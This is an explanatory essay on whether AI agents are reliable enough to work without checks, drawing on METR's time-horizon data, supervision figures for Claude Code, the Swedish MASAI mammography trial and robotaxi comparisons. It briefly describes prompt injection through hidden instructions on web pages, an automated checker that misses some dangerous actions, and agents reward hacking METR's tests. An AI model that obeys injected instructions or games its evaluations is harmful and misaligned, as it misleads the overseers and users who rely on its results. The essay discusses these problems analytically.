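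Repeated attempts at the same task help separate the two explanations. If an agent has a 50% chance of success on every task of a certain length, it will succeed twice in a row on 25% of them. If it always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the other half, it will succeed twice in a row on 50%. When Zhao applied a version of this test to METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling risk. For five leading models in METR's older data, the results suggested a rising risk, but in the newer data the results depended on how METR obtained the human times. The analysis also assumes that a long task is like a short one that goes on longer, which METR's data can't confirm.

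An AI agent tends to fail on the same tasks each time it tries them. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. According to Zhao, 83% of the sets of repeated attempts in METR's data were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

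Zhao also cites an analysis of how often agents succeed four times in a row. The 50% horizon (the task length at which the chance of success is 50%) was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter for four straight successes than for one. If attempts were independent and the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, it would have been four times shorter, because four attempts would carry the same risk as one task four times as long.

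Running an agent several times and taking the majority answer helps less than it seems, since the attempts often share the same mistake. A company may gain more by working out which tasks the agent handles well. Suppose an agent gets half of its tasks right 99.9% of the time and the other half right only 50% of the time. If the company can tell the two groups apart in advance, it can stop checking the reliable half and give the rest to people, instead of checking everything because the average is only about 75%. A robotaxi's operating domain similarly limits it to the driving it handles well, but a city's boundaries are much easier to define than the set of tasks an agent can do.

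*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes measuring an agent's consistency by whether it reaches the same outcome each time, takes similar steps, and uses similar amounts of computing and money. An agent's work is harder to audit when its steps vary, even if the results are good. But consistency alone doesn't make an agent reliable, because it can make the same mistake every time.

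### Test tasks and real work

The horizons are also uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR estimated a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so few tasks were left that could show its upper limit. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

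Each doubling of the time horizon doesn't necessarily mean the same amount of progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take people two minutes. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

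Company data suggest that agents are less reliable on real work than METR's trend implies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam used figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research staff's use of AI. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating METR's trend to the newest models gives tasks of nearly nine hours at the same success rate, 33 times the OpenAI figure.

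Part of this gap comes from how task times are measured. METR mostly uses the times of skilled contractors who are new to the project, and someone who already knows the code can be much faster (up to ten times, according to Naam). Sixteen minutes for a company's own researcher could therefore be up to 160 minutes on METR's scale, close to Mythos Preview's three hours. But even a tenfold correction leaves a threefold gap between the OpenAI figure and the extrapolation to newer models.

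METR has since added harder and less tidy tasks, and it published an update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, agents are still improving exponentially at some tasks but remain weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

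Automatic tests take the least effort in the areas where agents are already strongest. AI companies train models by trial and error on problems that a computer can grade, so the models improve fastest at those. Work that takes judgment is harder to train on and to check, so it is likely to need human reviewers for longer.

### How people supervise agents now

Users often relax their supervision as they gain experience. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can have it ask for permission before acting or let it proceed without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions and found that the agent was working by itself for longer. According to Anthropic figures cited in Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, new users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions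 do so in more than 40%. The same figures show that when the agent does ask, people approve 93% of its requests.

An approval rate of 93% doesn't show that users are careless, since most of the requests may be harmless. Judging how well users review requires knowing how many harmful requests they refuse. Anthropic could measure this by adding a few harmful requests to a controlled test and counting how many of them get approved.

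Dubach reports in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* that Karpathy was also checking agents much less by December, a few months after he described the march of nines to Patel. Karpathy said, "I can't remember the last time I corrected it." The models had improved a great deal, so his trust may be justified. But someone who checks less finds less to correct, so a lack of corrections is weak evidence that there were no errors.

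Some companies are replacing human approvals with automatic ones. For example, Claude Code has an "auto mode" that checks actions instead of asking the user about each one. The programmer Simon Willison thinks this is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, because they stop reading the requests. But he points out that auto mode would still have failed to prevent the action in 11% of the cases Anthropic reported. A check that catches 89% of dangerous actions adds just under one nine to the agent's own reliability. It doesn't get tired, but its errors may be correlated with the agent's, because similar models may misjudge the same situation.

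Willison worries more about prompt injection, in which somebody hides malicious instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. This makes the failure rate hard to interpret. A driver meets rare situations by chance, but an agent that fails on one web page in a million isn't safe if an attacker can work out how to write such a page and use it repeatedly.

Many businesses have been slower than programmers to stop supervising AI. Soon after METR published its result for Mythos Preview, Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argued that a new record wouldn't by itself persuade large American companies to hand over work.

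AI companies restored some controls in 2026 after their agents were involved in several hacking incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training or testing while they strengthened their safeguards. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown in developing the most advanced models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed.

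People also still direct AI research at Anthropic. METR studied the company's work for 11 weeks and reported in November that human researchers remained in control and used AI mainly as a research assistant. It saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. AI has therefore sped up Anthropic's work a lot without first becoming reliable enough to work alone.

### Breast screening

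Researchers have measured reduced review more carefully in medical imaging. In many European breast-screening programs, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to a system in which AI scored each mammogram for risk. Most mammograms in the AI group then went to one radiologist, and those with the highest scores went to two.

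The first results, in 2023, covered about 80,000 of the women. Radiologists using the AI did 44% fewer readings than those doing standard double reading for a group of similar size, and they found 244 cancers, compared with 203. At least one radiologist still read every image, and a second read those where an error was most likely, as the decision rule recommends.

Those results couldn't show how many cancers everybody had missed, so the researchers had to wait for cancers that appeared between screenings. Their results, published in 2026, showed no more of these in the AI group than in the other.

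Screening is easier to study than driving. Radiologists can look at an image again, while a car has to act at once. Cancer is also common enough in screening, at five or six cases per 1,000 women, for a trial of this size to compare the two methods. Road deaths are too rare for a trial of similar length to compare death rates between a few thousand robotaxis and human drivers. Even so, the Swedish researchers needed years to justify removing one of two human readers from most images, and they did not test removing both.

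### Is driving a good guide to other work?

In his interview with Patel, Karpathy said it would take about a decade to build agents that could work like an employee or intern, a view he said his years at Tesla had shaped. He expects that turning a demonstration into a reliable product will take a long time in serious software, as it has in driving, because a mistake can create a security hole and expose the data of hundreds of millions of people. Software also covers far more kinds of work than driving, which he called one of thousands of things that people do.

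Karpathy also expects delays unrelated to the models' abilities. Lawmakers, courts and insurers have to decide how to treat a new technology, and the public has to accept it. People have disabled Waymos by putting traffic cones on them, and Karpathy expects similar resistance to other kinds of AI.

Patel raised the further difficulty that coding agents work so quickly. An agent might make a serious mistake only once in seven years' worth of human work, but it would finish that work much sooner than a person would. If a company ran 1,000 copies, each five times as fast as a person, it would have about two serious mistakes a day. Mobileye makes the same argument about large robotaxi fleets.

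By contrast, much office work tolerates errors far better than driving does, so it doesn't need six nines. A programmer can discard a bad draft, run a test or go back to yesterday's version, and an error in an internal summary may waste a few minutes. Under the decision rule, a company can use an agent that fails one time in five if people can check its work and fix the failures with little effort.

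Agents also don't need a physical fleet. Waymo has to buy, equip, clean and repair a car for every few dozen trips a day, while running another copy of an agent takes only computing power. Patel added that a car needs a small model that reacts immediately, whereas most office work can use a larger, slower one. Karpathy largely agreed, saying that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world" and that he expected industry to adopt AI much faster where only software is involved.

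The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees with Karpathy about what a slow transition would mean. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, he argues that ten years is not much time, and that a gradual transition ends in the same place as a fast one. On this view, the history of self-driving cars may help us predict when machines will take over a job, but it gives little reason to think they won't.

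Each side's argument applies to only some office work. An agent that drafts a program can fail without doing much harm, but if the same agent installs the program on a bank's computers, it may do damage that nobody can undo. Driving is a fairly good precedent for installing the program but a poor one for drafting it. People will probably stop checking some parts of a job years before others, so a single date for automating the whole job can be misleading.

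METR's time horizons mostly measure work that tolerates errors. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticizes the tasks as unrealistic and notes that METR acknowledges few of them punish mistakes. In driving, one mistake can kill somebody. Rapid growth in these horizons is therefore good evidence that agents will do more drafting, but much weaker evidence that they can soon work unchecked where mistakes are dangerous.

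### Where driving is the easier case

Comparisons with driving usually assume that it is harder to automate than office work. In some ways it is easier to supervise and measure.

| | Driving | Much other work done by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human benchmark | 3.77 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's five areas | Few employers count how often their staff make mistakes |
| Counting failures | A crash usually leaves damage, and often a police report | A wrong figure may go unnoticed for years |
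| Safe stop | The car can usually pull over | Half-finished changes may be worse than none |
| Public reports | Companies must report crashes to NHTSA | Companies mostly choose what to publish |

Without a human benchmark, it is hard to say how many nines an agent needs. People are often far less reliable than six nines. Ord estimated from METR's early data that the skilled workers METR hired succeeded only about half the time on 90-minute tasks. Those workers were new to the projects, so the figure probably understates how well regular employees would do. A company that wants to replace its staff would have to measure their error rate on its own tasks.

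Failures are also harder to count when an agent can make bad work look good. METR has to check its test runs for "reward hacks", in which an agent gets a high score without really doing the task. It flags suspicious runs with software and by hand, and several people then review them. Robotaxi crash records are imperfect too, but when a robotaxi hits another car, the other driver knows about the collision.

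Stopping is simple for an agent that is only writing a draft, but harder for one that has moved half of a company's records to a new system or paid some of its suppliers twice. Companies can prepare by keeping backups and having agents make changes in small, reversible batches. A stopped robotaxi isn't always harmless, as the blocked ambulances in San Francisco and Austin showed, but engineers at least know what a safe stop should look like.

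Outsiders can check Waymo's safety claims because federal rules require crash reports and the company publishes its mileage. AI companies disclose much less about their agents' errors. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's November report because it considered the data proprietary. The company has promised six METR staff "employee-like" access to its offices and researchers. State laws and agreements with the White House are beginning to require independent audits, but for now each company decides how much METR can see.
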